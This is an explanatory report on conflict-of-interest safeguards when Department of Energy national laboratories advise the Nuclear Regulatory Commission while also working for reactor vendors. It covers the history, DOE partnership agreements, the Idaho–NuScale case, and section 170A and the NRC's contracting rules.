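# Conflict-of-interest safeguards for national laboratories that advise nuclear regulators and industry

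## Why the nuclear regulator relies on the Energy Department's laboratories

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities in the United States. Much of the specialized knowledge behind its decisions comes from the Department of Energy's (DOE) national laboratories, such as Sandia, Oak Ridge, Idaho and Pacific Northwest. The NRC pays these laboratories to test materials, develop accident simulations and help review license applications. But DOE promotes nuclear energy, and the laboratories also work on its reactor programs and for companies whose designs the NRC must approve. Conflict-of-interest rules that grew out of a 1978 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act govern how the NRC may use advice from organizations in that position.

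Suppose a company designs a reactor and pays a national laboratory to analyze how one component will hold up in service. The company then submits the design to the NRC for approval. The NRC wants its own analysis of the component, and the people best able to do it work at the same laboratory. If they find a fault, it may be in the advice the laboratory already sold to the company, and the laboratory may lose a client.

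The contracting rules in the NRC's *Organizational Conflicts of Interest* give nearly the same example, in which an invented firm, ABC Corp., offers to analyze a reactor component for the NRC while performing similar analyses for the manufacturer. The NRC would normally refuse the firm the contract because the firm's judgment could be biased, and it would have no reason to consider an exception because other well-qualified companies are available. Those rules cover companies, and the NRC's agreements with other government agencies follow separate procedures. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010) describes much the same conflict when a laboratory, or the organization that runs it, advises the NRC in a technical area where it also consults for a company the NRC regulates.

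The answer for ABC Corp. is easy because someone else can do the job. But the NRC has concluded that only the Energy Department's laboratories can do much nuclear work, at least without a long delay. That dependence stems from how Congress divided the government's nuclear work in 1974.

### The 1974 split

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave it sole control over atomic energy. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let private companies in, and the AEC both shared the cost of early power plants with them and decided whether those plants were safe. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) illustrates the conflict between these roles with the plant that became Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor (a type that can produce more fuel than it burns) in Monroe County, Michigan. A consortium of utilities applied to build it in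 1956. The AEC's own expert committee on reactor safety reported internally that there was too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC withheld the report from its congressional oversight committee and the governor of Michigan. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the AEC then issued a conditional construction permit.

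The staff of the AEC's oversight committee in Congress considered public hearings on construction permits, publication of safety reports, and a separate regulator. The first two became law in 1957. The staff thought the industry was too young for a separate regulator, and the AEC agreed in a 1961 study. By 1973, the AEC's director of regulation, L. Manning Muntzing, was telling Congress that it was time for one. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC, gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, and gave its development and promotion work to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which DOE absorbed a few years later.

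The Act separated licensing "and related regulatory functions" from the rest of the AEC's work. The laboratories went with development because they mostly worked on weapons, research reactors and new reactor types. DOE still authorizes reactors at its own sites. Ponangi and Lutz cite the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge and the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho, neither of which has ever gone through NRC licensing. If the NRC had inherited those sites, it would have been developing and operating reactors as well as regulating them, the arrangement Congress wanted to end.

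So the new regulator had to judge reactors without owning the facilities where the government studied them. Section 205 of the 1974 Act, as now codified, addresses this by establishing a research office inside the NRC, which may do research itself or contract for it, and by requiring other federal agencies to help. Under subsection (c), the heads of the development agency and every other federal agency must furnish the research services that the NRC considers necessary and requests, either through their own facilities or by contract, and the NRC must reimburse them. They must also give the NRC information and physical access to facilities so that it can develop its own expertise. Subsection (e) more generally requires each agency, subject to existing law, to provide whatever information and research services it has or can reasonably acquire.

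Management Directive 11.7, the NRC's internal procedure for placing and monitoring work at DOE laboratories, lists subsection (e) among the legal authorities the NRC most often uses to order work from another agency (NRC, 2017). The NRC also often uses the Economy Act of 1932, but mostly for administrative work such as financial services. A memorandum of understanding between the NRC and DOE, first signed in 1978 and revised in 1998, sets out the detailed terms. One NRC order to Sandia cites both the 1974 Act and the 1998 memorandum, and states that the work will not put DOE and its contractor in direct competition with private firms.

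Section 205 requires DOE to help when the NRC asks, but asking is optional. Under the directive, NRC staff must justify choosing a laboratory over a commercial firm on at least one of six grounds. The laboratory may have a unique combination of skills, special facilities, or access to proprietary information that the job requires. It may have built up knowledge on earlier projects that a commercial firm would need much time and money to match. The work may be urgent. Or the government may want to preserve an engineering capability at the laboratory in case of a national emergency.

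The knowledge a laboratory gains on each project makes it easier to justify choosing that laboratory for the next. In *Chairman Review of an Acquisition for Spent Fuel Transport Risk Assessment*, Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations, told the agency's chairman that staff wanted Sandia for the job because it followed on from a study Sandia had already done. A follow-on study can require a laboratory to build on its own earlier findings, or to correct them. Under the 2017 directive, staff may not use knowledge from earlier projects to justify giving a laboratory follow-on work unless they have first done enough market research to confirm that no commercial source is viable.

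### Owners, operators and payers

DOE owns the national laboratories, but outside organizations operate most of them under contract. These operators, which include companies, universities and nonprofits, manage the sites and employ the staff. In 2010 the inspector general counted 17 laboratories and described all of them as contractor-run, though DOE runs one itself, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. An engineer at Sandia who advises the NRC is therefore an employee of the operator, not a civil servant. A conflict of interest can arise from the laboratory's own projects or from the operator's other business, and the inspector general's description of the problem covers both.

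Most of the laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is a privately run research organization with a long-term relationship with a government sponsor and special duties to be objective. The sponsor gives it more access to data, staff and facilities than an ordinary contractor would get. In return, the center agrees to act in the public interest and not to compete with private firms. FFRDCs also work in fields other than energy, and include a cancer research laboratory and an Air Force policy research center.

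The NRC is a customer of the DOE laboratories, whose long-term tie is to their sponsor, DOE. The NRC itself sponsors one center, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses at Southwest Research Institute in Texas. In *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, Travers (1999), then the NRC's executive director for operations, reported that the NRC had sent the center a spent-fuel review after deciding that the DOE laboratory first proposed for the job would have a significant conflict. However, the center's charter limits the work it can take. Travers also expected more conflicts at the DOE laboratories as they expanded into commercial markets. The laboratories still work with companies. *DOE releases 2025 NEUP and NSUF funding* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) lists 2025 DOE research awards for projects that bring together Idaho, Oak Ridge and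 Pacific Northwest with the reactor developers TerraPower and Radiant.

DOE is also by far the laboratories' largest funder. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that its laboratories spent $1.01 billion on research they chose themselves in fiscal year 2025. That was 4.25 percent of the cost base at all 17 laboratories, which implies a total of about $24 billion. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (*Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*), Sandia spent $4.6 billion in federal research money in fiscal 2025, 69 percent of it from DOE and 28 percent from the Defense Department. Pacific Northwest spent $1.6 billion, 77 percent of it from DOE.

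The clearest count of the NRC's own spending on DOE laboratories is from 2009. The inspector general reported that on July 13 of that year, the NRC had 186 active agreements with the laboratories, worth about $365 million in total.

| NRC office (July 2009) | Active agreements | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Regulatory Research | 119 | $151.5 million |
| New Reactors | 11 | $147.2 million |
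| Nuclear Reactor Regulation | 31 | $28.3 million |
| Federal and State Materials and Environmental Management Programs | 8 | $17.3 million |
| Nuclear Security and Incident Response | 10 | $9.4 million |
| Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards | 4 | $9.2 million |
| International Programs | 3 | $2.3 million |
| All offices | 186 | $365.1 million |

These figures cover the life of each agreement, usually one to five years, so they overstate what the NRC spent in any single year. The research office and the Office of New Reactors, which reviewed applications for new plants, account for more than four-fifths of the money. The research office had many agreements averaging about $1.3 million, while the Office of New Reactors had eleven averaging more than $13 million. Laboratory staff thus supported individual licensing decisions as well as background research. The oldest agreement on the list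 had run since 1997 and covered Pacific Northwest's environmental reviews for plants seeking license renewal.

For recent years, federal statistics give only an upper limit on the NRC's research spending at the laboratories, because they group the NRC with "other" agencies. In fiscal 2025, those agencies together funded about $82 million of research at Sandia and $26 million at Pacific Northwest, less than 2 percent of the federal research money at either. These figures exclude work that does not count as research, such as help with a license review. The NRC therefore provides a small part of the laboratories' income, which affects its bargaining position when it asks one to turn down other work to keep its advice impartial.

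### What counts as an organizational conflict

Under the NRC acquisition regulation, an organizational conflict of interest exists when a contractor has present or planned interests related to its NRC work that may weaken its ability to give impartial, technically sound and objective advice, or may give it an unfair competitive advantage. The inspector general's description for laboratories also includes past interests. Because the definition uses the word "may", the NRC has to show only that the organization's interests could bias its judgment, not that anyone slanted a result.

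An organizational conflict of interest differs from a personal one. An engineer who owns shares in a reactor vendor has a personal conflict when she reviews that vendor's design, and her employer can resolve it by giving the review to a colleague. Reassignment doesn't resolve an organizational conflict, because the colleague works for the same laboratory, which still has the vendor as a client. The conflict remains even if everyone on the project is scrupulous and owns no shares. Under the regulation, a contractor's reputation for resisting temptation is therefore irrelevant to whether a conflict exists.

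The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress and also rules on disputes over federal contracts, sorts organizational conflicts into three kinds, and the NRC uses the same scheme in Management Directive 11.7:

- **Biased ground rules.** An organization shapes the terms of a competition that it or an affiliate will later enter, as when a laboratory drafts the NRC's specification for a study of cracked steam generator tubes and its operator then bids for the study.
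- **Unequal access to information.** An organization learns things from its government work that rival bidders cannot see, such as unpublished inspection data on those same tubes.
- **Impaired objectivity.** An organization judges its own work, or work in which it or a client has a stake, as when the NRC asks a laboratory to review an accident analysis code that the laboratory wrote.

The NRC gives further examples of impaired objectivity. In one, a laboratory helps inspect maintenance at ten nuclear plants while developing a maintenance program for the industry at the request of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. In another, a laboratory reviews the control systems of an advanced reactor for which it has applied for NRC design approval. In a third, the NRC asks a laboratory to analyze the consequences of fires involving sodium, which some fast reactors use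 as a coolant and which burns in air, while other work at the laboratory supports design changes to make such fires less likely. Even without a commercial client, a laboratory that has spent years on a safety improvement has its own reasons to find that the improvement works or that the problem it solves is serious.

Conflicts of interest in bidding mostly cost money. A rival loses a contract it should have won, or the government pays too much, but the NRC may still get a sound analysis. The remedies are also fairly simple, since the NRC can bar the organization and its affiliates from the later competition or give every bidder the same data. Rivals help find these conflicts too, because a firm that suspects an unfair contest has good reason to complain. When the NRC orders work from a laboratory under an interagency agreement, there is usually no rival bidder, so the directive relies on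 the NRC, the laboratory and its contractors to notice the problem themselves.

Impaired objectivity affects the safety advice itself, and the directive calls it the kind of conflict "hardest to mitigate or eliminate". The conflict often comes from the same work that gave the laboratory its expertise. The team that wrote an accident code knows its weak points better than anyone, but it also has a stake in how the code is judged. If the NRC goes elsewhere, it may get an independent reviewer who understands the code much less well. Bias is also hard to see in the finished report. Analysts choose which accident sequences to model, what failure rates to assume and how to interpret ambiguous tests, and a series of choices that all lean slightly one way can look like ordinary engineering judgment. The NRC staff who receive the report have to detect this bias, often in a subject where they went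 to the laboratory because they lacked the expertise themselves.

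## What the laboratories do for DOE and reactor vendors, and how DOE controls it

A reactor vendor can get help from a DOE laboratory in four main ways. It can pay the full cost of the work, share a research project with the laboratory, sign a commercial contract with the laboratory's operator, or win a voucher that DOE spends at the laboratory on the vendor's behalf. These routes differ in how much the laboratory or its operator stands to gain from the vendor's success, and in how much the NRC could learn about the work from public records.

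### Four ways to hire a laboratory

The simplest arrangement is fully reimbursable work. DOE called this "Work for Others" until a technical rule, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Regulation* (2015), renamed it "Strategic Partnership Projects" without changing anyone's rights. Other federal agencies use the same program, so it can cover both NRC orders and vendors' orders. The Department of Energy's *Strategic Partnership Projects Program (Non–DOE Funded Work)* (2015), the clause in operators' contracts that authorizes this work, requires the customer to reimburse the full cost. The Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), the current order for customers outside the federal government, lets a company pay with federal funds it received earlier if the terms of that funding allow it. A vendor could therefore use part of a DOE grant to pay a DOE laboratory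 for work.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a joint project. The Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026) requires the company to contribute, but it can provide staff, equipment or intellectual property instead of cash. The operator may claim title to what its employees invent, and the company gets an option on an exclusive license in a field of use that the two sides agree on beforehand. So an operator could own a patent on a reactor component that the NRC later has to assess.

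Under an Agreement for Commercializing Technology (ACT), the vendor contracts with the operator, and the federal government is not a party. DOE's *Agreements for commercializing technology* (2024), the standard clause, lets the operator use laboratory staff and government equipment and charge the client more than the full cost. In return, the operator takes on liabilities and other risks that private customers normally bear. It may also keep rights in the inventions and commercialize them. The clause also covers studies, training and technical assistance, so a vendor could use an ACT to buy analysis for a license application. DOE authorized the agreements after a six-year pilot, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Authorizes Natl Lab-Contractor Agreements for Commercializing Technology*.

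Vouchers come from DOE's Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear (GAIN), a program led by Idaho National Laboratory. DOE pays a laboratory to do the work the winning company proposed and gives the company no cash. The company contributes at least 20 percent of the cost in money or in kind.

| Route | Who pays | Who approves | Who owns the results | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
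| Strategic Partnership Project | The company, in full | A DOE contracting officer, or the operator within a scope DOE approved earlier | Depends on the agreement; DOE can waive the government's patent rights | The company's proprietary data stay confidential, and new data may too |
| CRADA | Both sides contribute | Same as above | The operator may own its inventions; the company has a license option | New data can stay confidential for up to 30 years |
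| ACT | The company, sometimes above cost | A DOE contracting officer, for each project | The parties divide the rights under a standing DOE waiver | The client can mark data as protected; most records belong to the operator |
| GAIN voucher | Mostly DOE | DOE selects the winners | Usually CRADA terms | DOE announces the company, laboratory and topic; CRADA terms usually cover the data |

DOE's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026) requires the department to make the results of research it funds or supports public in a timely manner, within legal limits. Those limits include the commercial-data protections listed in the table. The data a vendor most wants to protect probably bear on its license application.

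### Who checks a new client

Over the past decade DOE has given operators more say over which private customers they accept. The Department of Energy's order *Strategic Partnership Projects* (2016) required a DOE contracting officer to make sure that each project fit the missions of DOE and the laboratory, did not harm DOE's programs there, did not compete directly with private firms, and did not leave DOE with a damaging future burden. The order classed this as a government job and barred DOE from delegating it to a contractor, although contractors could sign agreements on standard terms that DOE had approved.

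The order that took effect for private customers in August 2026 allows a "master scope of work", in which the contracting officer approves a category of work in advance and the operator decides whether each new project falls within it. The operator must send DOE a written determination, which DOE can review. If DOE finds that an operator has misused a delegation to approve projects, it must withdraw the delegation at once. The same procedure applies to cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs).

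This shortcut is for low-risk work. The Department of Energy's order lists the relevant risks as statutory, financial and national security risks, and risks to human or animal subjects. It does not list conflicts with the laboratory's NRC work. An official could perhaps treat such a conflict as a statutory risk, since the Atomic Energy Act restricts conflicts in NRC contracts, but the order contains no instruction to do so. An operator could therefore use the shortcut for a reactor vendor's project while advising the NRC on the same reactor.

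DOE has also loosened the record-keeping rules for its offices. A 2005 order (Department of Energy, 2005) required an annual summary report on outside work and a file on every active project listing its customer, cost and dates. The 2016 order dropped the annual report but kept the file. The 2026 order for private customers requires only enough summary information to meet reporting requirements and answer requests, though DOE still sends Congress an annual report on its technology partnerships. For ACTs, operators must report the number of agreements, the money received and the number of new clients each year. Neither the 2026 order nor the ACT clause requires anyone to record whether a client has an application before the NRC. Even an exact total of vendor payments to the laboratories would not show how much of that work overlaps with the NRC's.

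### Idaho and NuScale

Idaho National Laboratory, which Battelle Energy Alliance runs for DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy, has worked for both the NRC and DOE on how water-cooled reactors behave in accidents. Idaho engineers developed RELAP5, which simulates the loss of a reactor's coolant, for the NRC, and later developed a version for DOE called RELAP5-3D. NuScale Power, a company that designs small reactors, built its own accident code from the DOE version. Idaho also develops SAPHIRE, which NRC staff use to estimate the risk of accidents, and wrote the NRC's 2011 manual for SAPHIRE version 8.

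From mid-2015, NuScale also planned to build at the Idaho laboratory's site, where a group of municipal utilities based in Utah began work on a plant of NuScale reactors, at first under an earlier DOE award to NuScale. The company applied to the NRC for design certification at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. During those six years, the NRC was reviewing a reactor whose designer used an Idaho-derived code and planned to build its first plant on the laboratory's land.

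These overlaps would have made it hard for the NRC to ask Idaho for a disinterested opinion on NuScale. An Idaho specialist asked to check the company's accident analysis might have had to judge software derived from the laboratory's own. A bad result would have threatened a project at the laboratory's own site, paid for by the laboratory's parent office in DOE. The overlaps don't prove that the same engineers served both sides or that anyone slanted an analysis.

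In October 2020, DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy agreed to pay $1.36 billion toward a plant expected to cost $8.03 billion. It awarded the money, without seeking competing bids, to the Carbon Free Power Project, a company owned by the utilities' group. The office had already committed about $586 million to help NuScale bring its reactor to market, more than the combined value of all the agreements the NRC had with DOE laboratories in July 2009. Some of DOE's earlier support went toward winning the NRC's design certification and preparing the plant's license application.

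The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Department of Energy's Oversight* (2026) examined how the office managed the project and concluded that the long history of awards had created "inherent pressure" to get the reactor deployed, even though industry interest was weak. The plant needed customers for all of its 720 megawatts to secure financing, but utilities had signed up for 213 megawatts in July 2019 and only 118 by the time of the award. DOE's reviewers still judged the developer's plans adequate, and their written review did not assess the shortfall. The office also never analyzed whether its past spending or its hopes for the project were biasing its decisions. A DOE guide recommends watching for such biases, but the auditors did not cite a rule requiring a written analysis.

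NuScale and the developer ended the project in November 2023, after DOE had paid about $183 million. DOE had agreed to cover a larger share of the early costs, and the developer was to make up the difference later. Under the agreed overall split, DOE's share of the money spent would have been about $39 million, so the auditors questioned the other $143.5 million.

DOE rejected the main conclusion as "a flawed and overly critical assessment" of its project management, but accepted four of the five recommendations. Officials also argued that the project had produced work that could help later plants, including a complete license application and design work for the site.

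The audit dealt with customers, costs and contract management, and made no finding about safety advice. Its evidence of bias is also indirect. The auditors inferred the pressure from the history of awards and did not document any official's decision that resulted from it. But the Office of Nuclear Energy told the auditors that it measured success by whether the reactor was operating and connected to the grid, and a commercial plant can't operate without the NRC's approval. A laboratory that found a serious fault in the design would have delayed a result that its main funder had spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to reach.

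DOE also has a stake in vendors other than NuScale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that by November 2025 DOE's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations had committed more than $18 billion to about 100 projects in fields including advanced nuclear energy, hydrogen and carbon capture. DOE is also overseeing a pilot program in which ten companies aim to demonstrate small reactors (Camacho 2026, *IG cites DOE oversight ‘failures’ on NuScale nuclear project*).

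### Whether DOE's controls protect the NRC

The broadest control comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchasing. Its section on *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires each center to be objective and independent, have no organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. The government rewrote this part of the regulation in 2025 but kept all of these duties, as a marked-up copy shows (*Research and Development Contracting*, 2025).

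The duty to be objective has no stated exceptions, so it should cover advice to the NRC. The duty to disclose is owed only to the sponsor, which is DOE for Idaho, Oak Ridge and the other DOE laboratories. The regulation defines a "nonsponsor" as any other organization, inside or outside the government, that funds specific work at the center. The NRC is therefore a nonsponsor, like a reactor vendor, and this rule gives it no right to see the laboratory's list of clients. It could ask DOE for the list under the 1974 Act, but laws that protect commercial data may limit what DOE can share. NRC staff would also have to suspect a conflict before they knew what to ask for.

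DOE also checks whether a center has stayed objective. A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and before renewing it the sponsor reviews how well the center meets the sponsor's needs, including whether it has remained objective and independent. An agency that funds reactor vendors therefore decides whether a laboratory like Idaho is objective enough. The regulation bars a center from competing with private firms for most federal contracts, but its parent organization and sister companies may do so in their own businesses.

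The conflict clauses in operators' contracts are more specific. DOE's standard clause is meant to prevent bias in the work an operator does under its DOE contract. The ACT clause also requires the operator to avoid or mitigate conflicts between commercial deals and its "functions under this M&O contract" (its management and operating contract with DOE). The operator normally needs DOE to approve a plan for managing conflicts before it signs any ACTs.

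The NRC could reasonably argue that these clauses also protect its work. DOE places outside work, including work for federal agencies, onto the operator's contract, so advice to the NRC could count as one of the operator's functions under it. But a DOE contracting officer reviews the plan and decides whether to approve it. The ACT clause gives the NRC no part in that decision and doesn't require anyone to notify it. The plan must include sections that mainly protect DOE or the client. One, called "Full Disclosure", is about telling ACT clients that other, possibly cheaper, kinds of agreement are available. Others stop the operator from giving ACT work special priority, address deals with the operator's own affiliates, and let DOE question which inventions the operator attributes to an ACT.

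DOE has split the old Order 481.1, which governed outside work, into one order for private customers and one for federal agencies. The federal order, the Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), cites DOE's duty to provide research services to the NRC as one of its authorities. It keeps the four tests from the 2016 order, which protect DOE's missions, programs and resources and the interests of private competitors. A federal customer must also confirm in writing that the request has a legal basis, meets competition rules and, as far as it knows, won't put the laboratory in direct competition with private firms. The order doesn't require anyone to ask whether the laboratory is working for a company that the customer regulates.

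A DOE field office that wanted to add a conflict check for NRC work might not be able to, because the order forbids review and approval procedures that are more burdensome or restrictive than its own requirements. This restriction is presumably meant to keep projects moving.

DOE's rules could still help the NRC by accident. A laboratory that turned down a vendor to protect a DOE program would have one less conflict if the NRC later asked it for work. DOE could also share what it knows about a laboratory's clients, and the clause allows it to attach conditions to an ACT that take the NRC's work into account. But none of the rules requires DOE to consider the NRC when making these choices, so the NRC has to rely mainly on its own screening when it places an order.

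### Should the laboratories serve both sides?

DOE says it lets its laboratories work for outsiders because this gives companies access to specialized equipment and expertise that the private sector can't adequately supply, saves the government from duplicating facilities, and helps the laboratories keep their skills. A test reactor or a shielded room for examining spent fuel is expensive to run even when nobody is using it, and a team of specialists may break up if it has work for only a few months a year.

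The NRC benefits from this arrangement. Its own orders make up a small part of the laboratories' income and would probably not be enough to support such facilities. An engineer who has spent years testing new fuel for companies is also likely to know how it fails, which measurements are unreliable and what a vendor might leave out of an application. If the laboratories turned away vendors to stay independent, the NRC might get advice from people who have fewer conflicts but not as much recent experience.

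The problem is that vendors and the NRC turn to the same laboratory because both lack alternatives. The Atomic Energy Act lets DOE offer its laboratories to others when private facilities are unavailable, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science*. The NRC often goes to a laboratory for the same reason, so vendors are most likely to need a DOE laboratory in the fields where the NRC has the fewest alternatives.

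Working on a vendor's project keeps a team's skills current, but the team may also absorb the vendor's assumptions about which accidents are plausible and which data to trust. When a vendor and the NRC both want the same few specialists, the vendor may have more to offer. Under an ACT, it can pay the laboratory's operator more than the work costs, and the operator may gain patents, while the NRC can offer neither profit nor a share in a product.

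How serious a conflict is depends largely on how many groups can do the work. If several laboratories have the skills, one can advise the vendor and another the NRC. If only one does, every vendor project it accepts may deprive the NRC of its best source of independent advice, and DOE's orders don't require anyone to consider that loss before approving the project. Moving the work to a second DOE laboratory solves only part of the problem. That laboratory may have no ties to the vendor, but it still gets most of its money from DOE, which may be paying for the vendor's reactor.

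## The statute and the acquisition rules on contractor conflicts

DOE's orders do not require anyone to protect the impartiality of the advice the NRC buys, so the NRC relies on a law of its own, which Congress wrote in two steps. First, *Public Law 95-209* (U.S. Congress, 1977), an NRC funding act, required the agency to issue guidelines for deciding whether an organization seeking a contract had a conflict of interest that might impair its judgment or give it an unfair competitive advantage. The act became law on December 13, 1977, and the guidelines were due on December 31. The act did not require bidders to disclose anything, and the NRC could still hire an organization after finding a conflict.

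Less than eleven months later, the next year's funding act, *Public Law 95-601* (U.S. Congress, 1978), added section 170A to the Atomic Energy Act. The section requires bidders to disclose possible conflicts and bars the NRC from signing a contract until it has dealt with them.

Neither act gives Congress's reasons for section 170A or ties it to a particular scandal or biased study. Other parts of the 1978 act show that Congress was watching the NRC's outside spending closely. Regulatory research made up 49 percent of the $333 million that the act authorized. Any contract above $20,000 for research on domestic safeguards, which protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, needed a majority vote of the NRC's commissioners. The NRC also had to report to Congress every year on its use of contractors, consultants and the national laboratories. For each contract, the report had to cover the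 bidding procedure, the relation to earlier contracts, and how the amount spent compared with the amount agreed. Congress may have suspected that the NRC was repeatedly giving work to the same organizations without enough competition.

### What Congress required in 1978

Section 170A covers research, development, evaluation, and technical and management support, whether the NRC takes competing bids or negotiates with one organization. Before signing, the organization doing the work must give the NRC all the information the NRC considers relevant to whether it has a possible conflict. A possible conflict exists if the organization's other activities or relationships may keep it from giving impartial, technically sound or objective advice, or if the work may give it an unfair competitive advantage. The conflict only has to be possible, so an organization can't leave out a client just because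 it considers the relationship harmless.

The NRC must then evaluate the disclosure along with any other information it has. For example, if a license application in the NRC's files names the bidder as the applicant's consultant, the NRC must take that into account even if the bidder never mentioned it. The NRC may sign the contract only if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that conditions written into the contract have avoided it. An official who doesn't know whether a bidder works for a reactor vendor can't make either finding, so the NRC would by default refuse the contract.

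The one exception is that the NRC may sign despite a conflict it can't avoid if it determines that this is in the best interests of the United States and adds conditions to mitigate the conflict. Avoiding a conflict means removing it, for example by having the contractor give up a vendor's project until it finishes the NRC's work. Mitigating a conflict means limiting the damage while the conflict remains, perhaps by having outside experts check the analysis. In 2005, Congress relaxed the 1978 mitigation requirement for DOE and the operators of its facilities, as the notes to *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* (US Code, 2017) show.

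Section 170A contains no penalty for a false or incomplete disclosure. It left such details to rules that the NRC had to publish within 120 days, by early March 1979. Federal agencies can usually issue contracting rules without inviting public comment, but Congress removed that exemption for these rules. An early version was still in use a decade later, when the NRC attached it to a contract with Risk Management Associates (1989), an Albuquerque firm supplying the agency with computers. The current regulation keeps much of that version's wording.

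### Disclosure, decision and penalty

The NRC's *Part 2009* (1999) applies section 170A to companies. NRC staff must consider whether a bidder has conflicting roles that might bias its judgment on the NRC's work, and whether doing the work might give it an unfair competitive advantage. Staff must pay particular attention to advice and evaluations that directly lay the groundwork for regulatory decisions, future purchases and research programs. They must also look closely at any work at the site of a licensee (a company that holds an NRC license) or license applicant.

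A bidder or contractor has to disclose information when it:

- advises the NRC in a technical area where it also consults for any organization the NRC regulates;
- advises the NRC on the same matter, or a similar one, on which it is helping a regulated organization;
- evaluates its own products or services, or has had a substantial part in developing or marketing another organization's;
- would, because of the contract, take on a conflicting role that may bias its judgment, or gain an unfair competitive advantage;
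- seeks or performs work at a licensee's or applicant's site while working there for the NRC in the same technical area.

The disclosure requirement covers work in the same technical area, which is much broader than work on the same matter. A firm that studies pipe corrosion for the NRC has to disclose its corrosion work for any regulated utility, even at a plant unrelated to the NRC's study. The regulation suggests that the disclosure include the work's scope and dates and the name of someone at the client who knows about it. It does not list price, although the NRC's own examples show that price can decide the outcome. The contracting officer, the NRC official responsible for the award, can ask for more information.

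The officer must then determine whether a conflict exists. If one does, the officer can disqualify the bidder, avoid or eliminate the conflict, or award the contract under a waiver. A bidder can try to resolve the conflict by offering to do all the work except the part that creates it. The NRC will consider such an offer, but must reject it if it considers the missing part essential and leaving it out would put the other bidders at a disadvantage.

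The contractor's duties continue after the award. In *Review of Draft Proposed Rule on Acquisition Regulation (NRCAR)*, Meyer (1992) returned a draft of the standard contract clause with editorial corrections. The draft requires the contractor to turn down any consulting work that may create a conflict while the contract lasts. If the contractor suspects that a new job might do so, it needs the contracting officer's written approval before accepting. It may not help a licensee through an NRC inspection or review of the same kind of work that it does for the NRC, except to explain or defend its own earlier work. If it discovers a conflict after the award, it must report the conflict immediately in writing, and the NRC can terminate the contract.

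Subcontractors have similar duties. The contractor must obtain conflict statements from consultants and subcontractors whose services cost more than $10,000, and include the conflict clause in its agreements with them. Without this rule, a company with no conflicts of its own could win an NRC contract and pass the sensitive analysis to a firm that works for the vendor. The $10,000 threshold comes from the 1978 act, so inflation has brought smaller jobs under the rule.

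The NRC can debar a contractor, excluding it from later NRC contracts, for breaching the restrictions or for intentionally misrepresenting or hiding a relevant interest. The contracting officer reports the facts to the head of contracting, who refers suspected misconduct on an NRC contract to the inspector general. The NRC's senior procurement executive decides whether to debar the contractor after consulting the agency's lawyers. The contractor has 30 days to respond and can get an informal hearing if it disputes the facts. It can then appeal within 90 days to the executive director for operations.

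Debarment has two weak points. Debarment for nondisclosure requires intent, so a company that carelessly overlooked a client has a defense. The NRC may also hire a debarred contractor if not doing so would seriously harm the agency's programs and prevent the agency from carrying out its mission, so the threat of debarment is least credible against a contractor that the NRC can't replace. The government can also go to court over nondisclosure, as it did against the NRC contractor SAIC.

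### How the NRC judges a conflict

The NRC concluded that it could not write criteria that would settle every case in advance, so the regulation relies on nine examples. All involve a fictional firm, ABC Corp. In one, the NRC would refuse to hire ABC Corp. to analyze a reactor component while the firm was doing similar work for the manufacturer.

Whether the NRC sees a conflict depends largely on whether a contractor's clients have a stake in the work. In one example, ABC Corp. bids to analyze a component found in only one type of advanced reactor. Its projects for several utilities have nothing to do with the component, so the NRC could normally hire it, with a clause that bars it from similar work for the reactor's developer during the contract. In another example, the firm bids to map seismological features of the Appalachian fold belt while studying seismology for several utilities in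 the eastern United States. It has to disclose those studies because they are in the same technical area, but the NRC would normally see no conflict because none of the utilities' sites is in the region to be mapped.

The NRC also considers how a company might use information it gains from the contract. In one example, ABC Corp. proposes a new system for evaluating a reactor component. The NRC would use the system to develop standards, and ABC Corp. would later sell it to industry. The NRC could hire the firm if it agreed not to use any results in its private business before reporting them to the agency. The NRC would then normally share data on the component's performance with others so that ABC Corp. didn't get a head start.

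In one example, ABC Corp. has two divisions, AD and BC. AD bids to help the NRC review license applications for fuel cycle facilities, which make or process nuclear fuel. BC is doing the same or similar work for an applicant or licensee. The NRC would not award AD the contract, because AD might have to judge BC's work. The conflict rules apply to ABC as a whole, even though its divisions are separate. This makes financial sense because ABC would bear the loss if AD's report led BC to lose a client, and AD's managers would know it. The regulation's definition of a contractor also includes its affiliates, directors, chief executives and proposed consultants, so a company can't get around the rule by moving the industry work to a sister company.

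Treating a company as one body works only if its divisions know about each other's clients. In the early 1990s the NRC planned to require contractors to report new work for licensees at least 15 days in advance. Taylor (1992), the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners in *Final Rule on Organizational Conflicts of Interest* that some diversified companies found this difficult, because the division working for the NRC might not hear about other divisions' work in time. Taylor proposed letting the contracting officer excuse a late report if the contractor had made a diligent effort to find out. This concession was reasonable, but it meant the NRC might learn of a conflict only after the company had taken on the work.

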